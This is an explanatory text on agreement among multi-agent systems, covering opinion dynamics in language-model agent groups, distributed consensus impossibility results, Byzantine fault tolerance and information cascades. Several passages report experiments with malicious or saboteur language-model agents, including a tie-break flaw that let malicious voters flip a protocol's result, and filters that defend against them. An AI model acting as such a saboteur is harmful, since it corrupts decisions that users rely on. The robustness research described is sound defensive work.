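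Later simulations support checking the effect of the update schedule case by case. In *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game*, players on a grid reached very similar results under both schedules. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* picks players in random order to keep oscillations from trapping the group. This is sensible if the oscillations would be an artifact of the simulation, but it would hide a real effect if the actual players moved at the same time.

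The realistic schedule depends on the system. According to *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, synchronous updates suit populations whose generations don't overlap, and asynchronous updates suit populations whose generations do. Software for language-model agents often runs in rounds, so the product itself can oscillate. The oscillation may not appear in a group whose agents reply whenever they are ready.

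### Frozen and oscillating language models

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) ran over 10,000 communities of language-model agents, 9,600 of them in the main experiment. Each community in the main experiment had 32 agents built on the same model (GPT-4o-mini, Gemma-3n-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama-3.1-8B). The questions were 40 competition maths problems and 20 political statements, each with two options. The agents exchanged short messages for eight synchronous rounds, and each agent saw only the latest messages.

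The agents' prompts differed in the persona or solved maths problem they contained. Links ran both ways and were either friendly or unfriendly, so each prompt sorted messages by whether the agent tended to agree or disagree with their source. The researchers asked for answers without reasoning and kept only questions on which the agents' answers varied. These choices make the groups easier to sway than a panel that reasons step by step.

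El and colleagues fitted a version of the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Let s_j be +1 or −1 according to agent j's current answer. The chance that agent i answers +1 next is 1/(1 + e^(−h_i)), with

h_i = a·(sum of s_j over friendly neighbours) + b·(sum of s_j over unfriendly neighbours) + g_i.

Here g_i is the agent's own leaning on the question. The fitted a ranged from 0.99 to 3.03 across models and question types, while b never exceeded 0.73 and was clearly negative only for GPT-4o-mini on political statements. Most agents therefore still moved slightly toward sources they supposedly disagreed with, which helps explain why the groups usually moved toward consensus instead of splitting into two stable camps.

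These weights are the same in both directions, so the energy argument applies except for the randomness in each answer. Without randomness, every agent under synchronous updating would eventually either stop changing or switch every round. The observed groups resembled this. In most settings, agents that never changed sides were the most common, followed by "oscillators", which switched at least three times in eight rounds. Relatively few agents switched once or twice. El and colleagues note that synchronized updates can produce oscillations in a system with an energy.

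The resemblance doesn't prove that the schedule caused the oscillations. An agent in a strict two-round cycle would switch in all eight rounds, but an undecided agent could easily switch three times by chance. The influence also wasn't perfectly symmetric. When the researchers let the weights depend on whether a neighbour was right, all four models gave friendly neighbours more influence if they had the correct answer than if they had the wrong one. This asymmetry is probably part of why groups moved from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

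The fitted model predicted the next round with a balanced accuracy of 75% to 86%. A rule that always copies the current answer would score 50%. Starting from only the initial answers, the model scored 61% to 77%. It predicted too many oscillators but came close to the overall mix of group outcomes. Individual groups were harder to predict because four runs with the same agents, network and question often ended differently.

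El and colleagues then reran the experiment with GPT-4o-mini agents updating at random times. On average, each agent updated once every two time steps, or four times in the whole run, and no two updated at once. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions from the fitted continuous-time model and from a simple forecast that every agent keeps its initial answer. Both percentages are for the setting closest to the data used for fitting.

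| Schedule and questions | Forecast of no change | Fitted model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synchronous, political | 73.2 | 80.0 |
| Synchronous, maths | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Random times, political | 78.3 | 80.4 |
| Random times, maths | 64.3 | 65.3 |

El and colleagues describe the asynchronous results as similar, and their fitted model beat every alternative they tried. But its lead over the forecast of no change shrank from 6.8 and 11.4 percentage points to 2.1 and 1.0. The agents updated only half as often as in the synchronous runs, so they had fewer chances to change. Running for 16 time steps would have made the comparison fairer. The researchers report only prediction accuracy for the rerun. Counting the oscillators would be a more direct test because, based on the energy argument, most should disappear if synchronous updating causes them.

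### When does a small bias become a consensus?

The same type of model predicts when a group will turn a slight preference into a shared one. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, considers N identical agents choosing between two options in synchronous rounds. Let m be the group's average answer, from −1 to 1. Apart from random variation, it changes as

m(t+1) = tanh[(λρN·m(t) + c)/T],

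where λ is how strongly agents conform, ρ is the share of the other agents that each one sees, c is an individual agent's bias and T is the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

With no bias and an almost even split, tanh(x) is close to x, so each round multiplies the lean m by λρN/T. A small lean grows if this factor is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With λ = 0.2, T = 1 and every agent visible (ρ = 1), the threshold is five agents. In a debate of three to ten agents, random variation makes the change around the threshold gradual instead of sharp.

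Okawa tested the prediction on tasks with no correct answer, such as choosing between the symbols O and I, and on practical tasks such as recommending investments. At low temperatures, small initial biases became a biased consensus within one or two rounds. Showing each agent fewer of the others weakened the effect, as the formula predicts. Mixing models also weakened it. Average final answers ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three copies of one model, and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups.

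Varying the temperature is an imperfect test of social influence because lowering it also makes each agent follow its own bias more consistently. In the formula, even agents that ignore each other (λ = 0) nearly all choose the same option if T is small enough. The first round, in which agents answer alone, provides the baseline needed to separate the two effects.

Okawa ran only synchronous debates, but the formula can be adapted to random turns. With r = λρN/T and no individual bias, m then changes at the rate −m + tanh(r·m), the form El and colleagues use for their continuous-time model. Near an even split, this rate is (r − 1)m, so a lean would grow when r is above 1, the same threshold as in synchronous rounds.

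The two schedules lead to different outcomes when λ is negative, meaning that agents tend to contradict the majority. In synchronous rounds with r below −1, each round reverses the group's lean and makes it larger, until the group swings back and forth between the two options. With random turns, the lean fades, much as it does under the minority rule. Okawa estimated a negative λ for GPT models on a task about gender bias, so such agents may exist in practice. Whether a group of them would oscillate depends on its size, how much the agents see of each other, and the temperature.

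## What agreement can be guaranteed when messages are late or out of order?

Designers of computer networks can choose the rule their agents follow, and they want one that always produces agreement, whatever happens to the messages. No deterministic rule can do this if messages can take any amount of time to arrive and even one agent may stop without warning. Agreement becomes possible if the designer can limit the delays, deliver messages to all agents in the same order, or let agents make random choices. Some tasks don't have this problem because their result doesn't depend on the order of messages.

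### The consensus problem

Distributed computing studies programs that run on several machines and cooperate by sending messages. Researchers in this field call the agents processes or processors. Each process starts with a value and makes one decision, which it can't take back. The University of Rochester's *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus* lists three requirements:

- Termination: every correct process decides in finite time.
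- Agreement: all correct processes decide on the same value.
- Validity: a correct process proposed that value.

Validity excludes the trivial rule of always deciding 0. It doesn't make the decision right, because a proposed value can be false.

Agreement and validity are safety properties, which rule out bad events such as two processes deciding differently. Termination is a liveness property, which requires something to happen eventually, in this case a decision. A safety violation happens at a definite moment and cannot be repaired afterward, but a group that has not yet decided may still reach a decision later.

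Three processes are enough to show how safety and liveness conflict. Suppose A holds 0 while B and C hold 1, and each sends its value to the others. If each waits for all three values and picks the smallest, they all decide 0, however late the messages are. But if A crashes before sending anything, B and C wait forever. If each instead waits for only two values, counting its own, B and C may hear from each other first and decide 1, while A decides 0.

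### How a scheduler can postpone a decision forever

*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proved that no deterministic rule can guarantee that a group of processes will reach a decision when message delays have no limit, messages can arrive out of order, and the processes have no shared clock. The result holds even if at most one process crashes, none sends false messages, and every message to a working process eventually arrives intact. Under these conditions, a process can't distinguish a crashed process from a slow one.

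The scheduler chooses which process takes the next step and which waiting message, if any, it receives. A configuration consists of every process's state and all messages in transit. It is undecided, or "bivalent", if the group could still end at either 0 or 1 depending on the schedule. It is settled if only one outcome remains possible, even if no process can detect this yet. The proof assumes that some rule always works and derives a contradiction in three steps.

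First, at least one starting configuration must be undecided. Suppose they were all settled. Both outcomes are possible, so some starts lead to 0 and others to 1. We can turn a start that leads to 0 into one that leads to 1 by changing one process's starting value at a time, so at some step two starts that differ only in the value of a single process, p, must lead to different outcomes. But if p crashes before it does anything, the other processes can't distinguish the two starts, so they decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.

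Next, the scheduler can deliver any waiting message without settling the outcome, as long as it picks the right moment. Take an undecided configuration in which a message m is waiting for process p, and suppose, for contradiction, that delivering m would always settle the outcome, whatever steps came before it. Because both outcomes are still possible, m would settle it on 0 at some moments and on 1 at others. Two of these moments, one step apart, would then give opposite outcomes. Say delivering m gives 0 at the earlier moment and 1 after process q takes one more step.

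If q and p are different processes, their steps don't interfere, so both orders produce the same configuration, which can't be settled on both 0 and 1. If q is p, suppose p stops taking steps at this point. The others must decide without it because it may have crashed, but it may only be slow. After they decide, p can resume and either receive m immediately, which settles the outcome on 0, or take its other step first, which settles it on 1, and the decision the others made can't match both.

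Finally, the scheduler puts the processes in a queue. It finds a moment when the process at the front can receive its oldest message without settling the outcome, delivers the message, and moves that process to the back. By repeating this, it keeps every process running and delivers every message, but no process ever decides. No process crashes in this endless run. The proof needs only the possibility that one could, because the other processes must then be able to decide without it, whichever one it is.

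The theorem shows that such a schedule exists, but delays in an ordinary network are unlikely to fall at exactly the right moment every time. Fischer and colleagues note that consensus may still be solvable in practice. They also give a rule that works if a majority of processes are running at the start and none of them crashes later.

### How a shared order can replace a clock

The scheduler in this proof can keep processes waiting, delay messages and scramble their order. In 1987, Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus*, examined which of these powers it needs. They described a system by five features, each either favourable or unfavourable to consensus:

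- Processor speed: there is or isn't a limit on how much faster one processor can run than another.
- Delay: there is or isn't a limit on how long a message can take.
- Message order: messages to a processor arrive in the order in which their senders sent them, or in any order.
- Sending: a processor can send to everyone in one step, or to only one other.
- Receiving and sending: a processor can do both in one step, or needs separate steps.

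These features give 32 combinations. In four of them, consensus is possible however many processors crash, and every favourable feature is essential.

| Favourable features | How the processors can agree |
| --- | --- |
| Limited speed differences, limited delay | They use time-outs to detect crashes |
| Limited speed differences, ordered messages | They detect crashes by counting messages instead of measuring time |
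| Ordered messages, sending to everyone at once | They decide on the first value they receive |
| Limited delay, sending to everyone at once, receiving and sending in one step | They share their values and wait until no more can be on the way |

If any feature is removed from a row, the group can't tolerate two crashes, and in all but one case it can't tolerate even one. Dolev and colleagues prove that even when processors run in lockstep, consensus is impossible if messages can be late and out of order.

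The third row shows that message order matters separately from timing. Processors may be arbitrarily slow and messages arbitrarily late, but if all the processors receive the same message first, they can all decide on the value it contains. The shared order doesn't have to match the order in which the messages were sent.

Dolev and colleagues' rule of thumb for these results is that consensus can't survive t crashes if those crashes could hide an event, or the order of several events, from the other processors. In the last row of the table, if a processor can send to only one other at a time, the system tolerates one crash but not two, because a crash of both sender and recipient can hide a message. Similarly, if delays and speeds have no limit, a group can tolerate k − 1 crashes when k processors are guaranteed to receive messages in the same order, but not when only k − 1 are.

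When processes decide on the first value, the first message alone determines the answer. If A's 0 comes first in the earlier example, all three processes decide 0, although two of them started with 1. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose among the proposed answers, much as someone who orders transactions on a blockchain can favour some over others.

Getting every process to handle messages in the same order is exactly as hard as reaching consensus. Chandra and Toueg prove this in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996) by turning a solution to either problem into a solution to the other. Processes that handle messages in the same order can reach consensus by deciding on the first value delivered. Conversely, processes that can reach consensus can agree on an order even if messages arrive in different orders. Each process proposes the messages it has received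 but not yet handled as the next batch. The group uses consensus to choose one batch, and every process handles the messages in that batch in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order. Repeating this puts all the messages in one shared sequence.

Chandra and Toueg call delivery in a shared order "atomic broadcast". Fischer and colleagues use the same term for sending a message to everyone in one step, which doesn't determine the order of arrival. Their impossibility result holds even when messages can be sent this way.

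A single server can put all of a group chat's messages in one order, but if the server stops, so does the chat. Backup servers would still need consensus to continue the same sequence.

### Ways round the impossibility

The survey *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* lists four ways to escape the theorem: random choices, timing assumptions, failure detectors and stronger synchronization mechanisms.

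The timing assumptions needed to guarantee agreement can be fairly weak. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies networks between the synchronous and asynchronous extremes. In one version, a limit on message delay exists but nobody knows it. In the other, the designer knows the limit, but it holds only after some unknown time. Simply guessing a limit doesn't work, because if the guess is too short, processes may treat slow processes as crashed.

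Some consensus protocols guarantee agreement and validity however late messages arrive, but guarantee termination only once the network delivers messages on time for long enough. A process proposes a value and decides on it only after enough other processes confirm that they have switched to it, so that no other value can be chosen later. If processors also run at unpredictable speeds, they can exchange messages to build a shared clock, using a variation on Leslie Lamport's logical clock.

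To tolerate t crashes, such a group needs at least 2t + 1 members, so ten agents can tolerate four crashes but not five. If the group had to tolerate five, two halves that temporarily couldn't reach each other might each assume the other had crashed, and they could then decide differently.

A failure detector handles timing separately from the rest of the protocol. In the version that Chandra and Toueg describe, processes regularly send messages to show that they are alive, and each process keeps a list of those it suspects have crashed. If a suspect turns out to be alive, the process removes it from the list and waits longer for its messages before suspecting it again. Even if the lists always contain some mistakes, consensus is possible as long as most processes are correct, some correct process eventually suspects each crashed one for good, and there is at least one correct process that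 all correct processes eventually stop suspecting. If the detector never becomes this reliable, the group may fail to decide, but it won't make conflicting decisions.

Processes can also escape the theorem by flipping coins. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, gave a protocol that reaches a decision with probability 1 if fewer than half of the processes crash, even against a scheduler that knows everything about the system. Decentralized Thoughts' *Asynchronous Agreement Part Two* (2022) presents it for 2f + 1 processes, of which f may crash. With three processes and one possible crash, each round works as follows:

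1. Each process sends its value to all the others and waits for two values, counting its own. If they match, it sends that value as a proposal. Otherwise, it sends a blank.
2. Each process waits for two of these new messages, again counting its own. If both propose the same value, it decides on that value. If only one contains a proposal, it adopts the proposed value for the next round. If both are blank, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

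Proposals in the same round can't conflict, because a process proposes a value only if two of the three processes hold it. If one process receives two proposals for 1, at most one process sent a blank, so any other process that receives two messages gets at least one proposal for 1. Every process still running then starts the next round with 1 and decides on it.

Suppose again that A holds 0 while B and C hold 1. A scheduler can arrange for B to propose 1 while A and C send blanks. It can then have B and C keep their 1s while A sees only blanks and flips a coin. If the coin gives 0, the scheduler can repeat this schedule, but the run can continue forever only if every flip gives 0, which has probability 0. The general argument is more complicated because the scheduler can react to coins as processes flip them. *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm* (Aguilera and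 Toueg, 2012) works through that argument.

The expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the size of the group. For example, if 20 processes each flip a coin, the chance that they all get the same result is about 1 in 524,000. But Ben-Or shows that the expected number of rounds stays constant if the number of faulty processes grows no faster than the square root of the group's size.

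Some tasks don't need a shared order. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) explains the CALM ("consistency as logical monotonicity") theorem of Hellerstein and Alvaro. A program is monotonic if new information can add to its results but never forces it to withdraw one. The theorem shows that processes can run a program consistently without coordinating if and only if the program is monotonic. For example, agents that add findings to a shared notebook end up with the same set of findings regardless of the order in which the findings arrive.

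Meiklejohn lists counting among the tasks that need no coordination, but this is true only for some questions. "At least three agents found an error" stays true as more reports arrive, but "Most agents found no error" may not, so the agents must know that all the reports are in before concluding it. Even with a shared notebook, language models may reach different conclusions if they read the same findings in different orders.

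### Agents that lie

A Byzantine agent can behave in any way, including sending different messages to different agents. According to *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), a fully connected synchronous group of N agents, B of them Byzantine, can guarantee exact agreement if and only if N ≥ 3B + 1. Tolerating one Byzantine agent therefore requires at least four agents in total. Deterministic protocols need at least B + 1 rounds of messages.

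The same bound is easy to derive for a network with unpredictable delays. An agent can safely wait for only N − B answers, counting its own, because the B Byzantine agents may stay silent. Two agents may rely on different sets of N − B answers, but these sets share at least N − 2B members. To guarantee that at least one shared member is honest, N − 2B must be greater than B, which means N ≥ 3B + 1. Otherwise, the Byzantine agents could lead two groups of honest agents to conflicting decisions, as *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) points out.

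Unforgeable signatures help a group tolerate more Byzantine agents only if message delays are reliably limited. Dwork and colleagues report that a synchronous group with signatures can tolerate any number of Byzantine agents, but a partially synchronous group still needs at least 3B + 1 members to tolerate B of them.

### Can language models follow such a protocol?

The classical protocols check whether values are identical, which is easy for numbers but not for paragraphs. Xu and colleagues tried to certify agreement on meaning by measuring the similarity of agents' explanations. Honest explanations often differed more from each other than from malicious ones, so a similarity filter couldn't separate the two. Requiring a stricter answer format reduced the variation among honest agents about twentyfold and made filtering possible.

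They also found a flaw in their own protocol that let malicious agents change the result. Five honest agents voted that the evidence for a claim was insufficient, and three voted that it supported the claim. Two malicious agents then voted "support", which tied the vote at 5–5, and the protocol's fixed tie-break order picked "support". Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed this.

Numbers avoid the problem of meaning, but small language models often fail to agree on those too. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents started with random numbers between 0 and 50 and had up to 50 synchronous rounds to agree on one of them. The agents had no reason to prefer any number over another. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without saboteurs succeeded. The success rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Across both models, it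 fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

The impossibility theorem doesn't explain these failures, because every message arrived on time and no agent crashed. If all the agents had adopted the smallest starting number, they would have agreed after one exchange. Instead, they were prompted to look at what most agents were proposing. If all whole numbers from 0 to 50 are equally likely, nearly nine in ten groups of four start with four different numbers, so they have no most common proposal to follow.

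Most were liveness failures, in which groups ran out of time. Warning Qwen3-14B agents in the prompt that malicious agents might be present contributed to this, reducing their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% even though there were none. When Berdoz and colleagues did add malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones, even one made the success rate collapse, but the groups still rarely stopped on an invalid result.

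Anand and Pappas ran a similar test with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each group had 15 honest agents, so the classical bound allows up to seven saboteurs, but groups often failed with far fewer. In sets of only ten trials, groups without saboteurs agreed 60% to 90% of the time. With two saboteurs, success ranged from 0% to 80%, depending on the temperature, the number of rounds and chance. More rounds didn't reliably help. These results are consistent with the theorem, which shows that a suitable rule exists, not that every group of agents follows one.

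A simple filter prevented most of the failures. Before each honest agent made its next proposal, the program removed the B lowest and B highest numbers from the list the agent saw. Success rose to between 90% and 100% in the temperature tests. Even groups without saboteurs agreed in all ten trials when the filter removed six numbers from each end, compared with 60% without the filter. That setting leaves at most three of the 15 values, so the agents have little left to disagree about. The saboteurs in these experiments pushed toward the ends of the range, where the filter removes them. Anand and Pappas caution that a cleverer adversary could propose numbers inside the honest range.

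These failures come from models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which are far behind the leading models of late 2026. The large gap between the two Qwen models suggests that capability matters, so the failure rates shouldn't be applied to stronger agents. Both studies used synchronous rounds, so neither tested how language models perform when messages arrive late or out of order.

### When agents change their minds after agreeing

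Language-model agents that keep talking may abandon an answer after most of them have accepted it, whereas a decision in a classical protocol is permanent. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, then answer 13, 17 and 13 after reading one another's reasoning. Stopping after the first round would give the wrong answer, 17.

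The Aegean protocol has a leader that collects answers and sends them back to the agents for revision. The leader accepts an answer only if at least α agents support it for β rounds in a row. By default, two of three agents must agree for two rounds. The leader doesn't have to wait for every agent, so it can stop slow agents once the others have settled the result.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, requiring one round of agreement gave 85% accuracy. Requiring two raised it to about 98%, and further rounds added time but no accuracy. In a test with GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Aegean averaged 8.0 seconds per GSM8K problem, compared with 49.2 seconds for a system that waited for every agent. Across four benchmarks, the two systems' accuracy differed by at most 2.5 percentage points.

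Aegean's proof of correctness relies on the strong assumption that an agent that reads several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. This assumption rules out harmful herding. It is contradicted by the experiment Ruan and colleagues present to support it. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 3% to 54.4% after seeing the work of DeepSeek-R1, which had solved 70%. If the assumption held, Llama would have reached at least 70%, so it must have failed on about one problem in six despite seeing a correct solution.

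After two stable rounds, the agents might still give a different answer in a third. Aegean makes the decision permanent by ending the discussion. This is reasonable if further discussion rarely helps, but the result depends on when the protocol stops.

The outcome can also depend on which agents are fastest. When five open models worked on olympiad problems, accepting the first answer to arrive took 17 seconds but gave almost no correct answers. Requiring three matching answers raised accuracy to about 43% but took 1,346 seconds. Deciding on the first value guarantees agreement when all agents receive messages in the same order, but it doesn't guarantee that the value is correct.

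Slow agents are the most likely to answer too late to affect the decision. When Ruan and colleagues timed three models on GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 8%. If the two fastest agents agree for long enough, the third agent's answer can't affect the result. Gemini's answers would therefore count more often than DeepSeek-R1's, even though the protocol gives every agent an equal vote.

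## Why does deciding one at a time produce herds?

When agents decide in turn and see only what earlier agents chose, two matching choices can outweigh the next agent's own evidence. This can start an information cascade, in which a long line of agents relies on the evidence of only two or three of them.

### The cascade model

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the standard model. People in a line decide in turn whether to adopt something, such as a new variety of corn. Before anyone sees evidence, adopting is equally likely to be right or wrong. Each person has one piece of private evidence, called a signal, which points to the right choice with probability p. Errors in the signals are independent. Everyone sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Someone whose evidence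 is evenly balanced flips a coin.

Suppose p is 0.7. The first agent follows its signal. The second can infer that signal from the first agent's choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel out and it flips a coin.

If the first two agents chose differently, their signals must have differed, so the third agent is in the same position as the first. If both adopted, the third has to consider how likely that was:

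- If adopting is right, both adopt with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × ½) = 0.595.
- If adopting is wrong, both adopt with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) = 0.195.

The odds in favour of adopting are therefore about 3.05 to 1. A contrary signal multiplies them by 3/7, which leaves 1.31 to 1, so the third agent should adopt regardless of its signal. Others therefore learn nothing about its signal from its choice. The fourth agent faces the same odds and also adopts, as does everyone after it, so the line is in a cascade.

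After two agents, the line is in a correct cascade with probability 0.595, in a wrong one with probability 0.195, and in neither with probability 0.21. In the last case, the next two agents start afresh. The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore

0.195 + 0.21 × 0.195 + 0.21² × 0.195 + … = 0.195/(1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.247,

or about 24.7%. For any p, it is (1 − p)(2 − p)/(2(1 − p + p²)).

If eleven such agents vote at the same time, the majority is wrong only when at least six signals are wrong, which happens 7.8% of the time. Even three voters, whose majority is wrong 21.6% of the time, do better than an endless line of agents deciding one at a time. In the line, a cascade starts after about two and a half agents have decided, on average, and because some choices are coin flips, they don't fully reveal those agents' signals.

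Less accurate signals delay cascades only slightly. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when signals are barely better than chance, the probability that no cascade has started after ten agents is below 0.1%.

The chance of a wrong cascade depends heavily on how agents break ties. If undecided agents follow their own signals, a cascade starts only after two signals in the same direction, and the chance that it is wrong is 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²) = 15.5%. If they copy their predecessor, the second agent always follows the first, and the whole line is wrong 30% of the time.

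| How agents with 70% accurate signals decide | Chance of a wrong result |
| --- | --- |
| In a long line, copying the predecessor in a tie | 30% |
| In a long line, flipping a coin in a tie | 24.7% |
| Three vote at the same time | 21.6% |
| In a long line, following their own signal in a tie | 15.5% |
| Eleven vote at the same time | 7.8% |

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached a similar conclusion. In one example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B. Before anyone gets a signal, A has a 51% chance of being better. Ninety-nine people then receive signals favouring B, but the one whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels out the first's, so the second person also chooses A because of its slight initial advantage. Everyone else reasons the same way, and all 100 end up at A. If the second person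 had gone to B, the third would have learned about that signal and chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm that the second person's choice does to later people the "herd externality".

Banerjee's main model has a continuous range of options, of which only one is right. Each person gets a signal with probability α, and a signal is correct with probability β. People without a signal copy others. Once two people have chosen the same option, later ones follow them unless their own signal matches an option somebody has already chosen, because such a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. However large the group, the chance that nobody ever chooses the right option is

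(1 − α)(1 − β)/(1 − α(1 − β)).

If α and β are both one half, this is one third. If people couldn't see each other's choices, a large group would almost certainly include some who chose correctly. An extra reward for being first to find the right option makes people hold out longer against the crowd, but only a very large reward eliminates herding.

### What prevents or breaks a wrong cascade

Showing agents their predecessors' signals as well as their choices prevents cascades. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare this with showing choices alone. Agents choose the same way in both cases until a cascade would start. After that, agents who see signals keep accumulating evidence, and enough contrary signals will change their choices. The eleventh agent can count ten earlier signals and its own, so it errs 7.8% of the time, the same as the vote. The order of the signals doesn't matter, because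 only their total affects the agent's choice.

More detailed choices can also reveal agents' evidence. In Banerjee's example, agents estimate a number on a continuous scale and their estimates converge on the truth. Suppose the agents in the adoption example reported the probability that adopting is right instead of just choosing. After the first agent adopted, the second would report 84% if its signal agreed and 50% if it didn't, so the third would know both signals. If the third saw only that the second adopted, it couldn't tell which signal the second had.

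Agents with very strong evidence can also break a herd. In the adoption example, no signal can change the odds by more than a factor of 7/3. Signals are unbounded if, however strong the existing consensus, there is some chance that the next agent has enough evidence to overturn it. For example, measurements with normally distributed errors occasionally give values so extreme that one answer becomes almost certain. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) is the usual source for the result that unbounded signals let the line of agents learn the truth. An agent that breaks a long run of agreement must have had strong evidence, so later agents take its choice seriously. But longer runs require stronger and rarer evidence to break, so learning may be slow.

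According to *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs*, learning requires unbounded signals when there are only two possible states of the world. With more states, agents' preferences also matter. Smith and Sørensen found that agents with different preferences can stop learning without forming a single herd. Each group keeps splitting between two actions, and nobody can draw a firm conclusion from the history of choices.

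A cascade is easy to disturb because it rests on so little evidence. Suppose a published report contradicts a cascade that the first two agents started. If the next agent's own signal also contradicts the cascade, the odds before it considers the report still favor the cascade by 1.31 to 1. A report that is right just 57% of the time is then enough to make the agent follow its own signal, even if a million others have already joined the cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasional public signals for agents whose own signals are 75% accurate. Without public signals, the thousandth agent is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. This rises to 0.86 with an average of one public signal per thousand agents, and to 0.98 with ten.

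However, public information can do harm if it comes before anyone has decided. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a weak early report can make some agents worse off, because it influences the first choices and so makes them less informative to later agents.

### Who should speak first?

When agents differ in accuracy, letting the most accurate one go first can waste everyone else's evidence. Suppose the first agent's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time. The second agent should always copy the first, so everyone makes the same choice, which is wrong 29% of the time. If the first agent's accuracy falls to 69%, the second follows its own signal, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 19.6%. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that, in general, later agents do better if the first is slightly less accurate than they are rather than slightly more.

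This seems to support having junior members speak first, as the lesser judges did in capital cases in the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) tested the idea on a committee whose experts each speak once before a chair decides. The experts care only about their reputation for having good information. An expert whose signal contradicts a strong consensus concludes that the signal is probably wrong and says what the audience expects. With two possible signals, this produces the same herding as the cascade model.

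In one of their examples, experts A, B, C and D have signals that are right 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3% of the time. The signals of A, B and C favour convicting a defendant, while D's favours acquittal. Together, the evidence favours conviction by 5 to 3. If the experts speak in order from least to most accurate, A and B raise the odds of guilt to 3 to 1. C's signal can change the odds only by a factor of 2.8, so C would recommend conviction whatever its signal, and the chair learns nothing from C's recommendation. D then recommends acquittal, which lowers the odds to 3 to 5, and the chair wrongly acquits. If D speaks before C, the odds are already 3 to 5 when C speaks, so C's recommendation depends on its signal and raises the odds to 5 to 3.

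For some committees of five or more, no speaking order brings out all the relevant evidence. If five experts are about equally good and the first two agree, none of the other three has enough evidence to contradict them, so the chair may never hear that all three had contrary signals. Ottaviani and Sørensen also construct a committee in which making one expert more accurate leads to worse decisions, even if the chair chooses the best order.

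When both answers start out equally likely, the chair can avoid this herding by asking everyone at the same time. But speaking in turn can work better if one answer starts out more likely. Suppose the initial odds of guilt are 2 to 1, and expert A's signal is right 62.5% of the time and expert B's 75%. If both report at once, A will say "guilty" regardless of its signal, because even an "innocent" signal would leave the odds of guilt at 1.2 to 1. If B speaks first and says "innocent", the odds fall to 2 to 3. A's signal can now change the decision, so A reports it truthfully. If B says "guilty", A's signal couldn't change the decision, so nothing is lost when A herds. Speaking in turn can therefore give experts the confidence to question a shared initial assumption.

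### When one vote decides for everyone

In the cascade model, each agent wants its own choice to be right. Committee members may instead care only about the group's decision, and then voting in turn need not lead to herding. Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, point out that a vote matters only when it is pivotal, or changes the result.

Suppose eleven people vote in turn between yes and no by simple majority, and each has a signal that is right 70% of the time. The seventh voter sees five yes votes and one no. A sixth yes would win, so the seventh vote changes the outcome only if the last four voters all choose no. In that case, if everyone else follows their own signal, the other ten signals are split five to five, and the seventh voter should follow their own signal too. The same reasoning applies to every voter whose vote could still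 matter, so when everyone follows their own signal, nobody can do better by switching. The group then errs 7.8% of the time, whatever the voting order.

Dekel and Piccione prove this more generally for voters who are symmetric, meaning that exchanging two voters and their information makes no difference. Suppose all voters use the same strategy in a simultaneous vote, that strategy responds to their signals, and nobody gains by deviating. Then nobody gains by deviating from it under any sequential schedule either. The result can fail if there are more than two options, or if some voters are better informed, because it then matters who voted yes. When a proposal needs unanimous support, order makes essentially no difference even if the voters differ. A vote matters only if everyone else votes yes, so each voter can assume this without seeing the earlier votes.

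The theorem doesn't rule out herding. Dekel and Piccione report that Fey and Wit each found another equilibrium, in which voters follow their own signals until one side leads by two votes, and everyone after that votes for that side. With the same eleven voters, this gives an error rate of about 16%. The outcome depends on whether voters expect others to keep using their own evidence.

### Acting together, again and again

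A simultaneous first round prevents agents from copying each other, but only until they see one another's answers. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies agents who all act at the same time in every round. Each agent gets a new private signal before every action and sees what the others did afterward.

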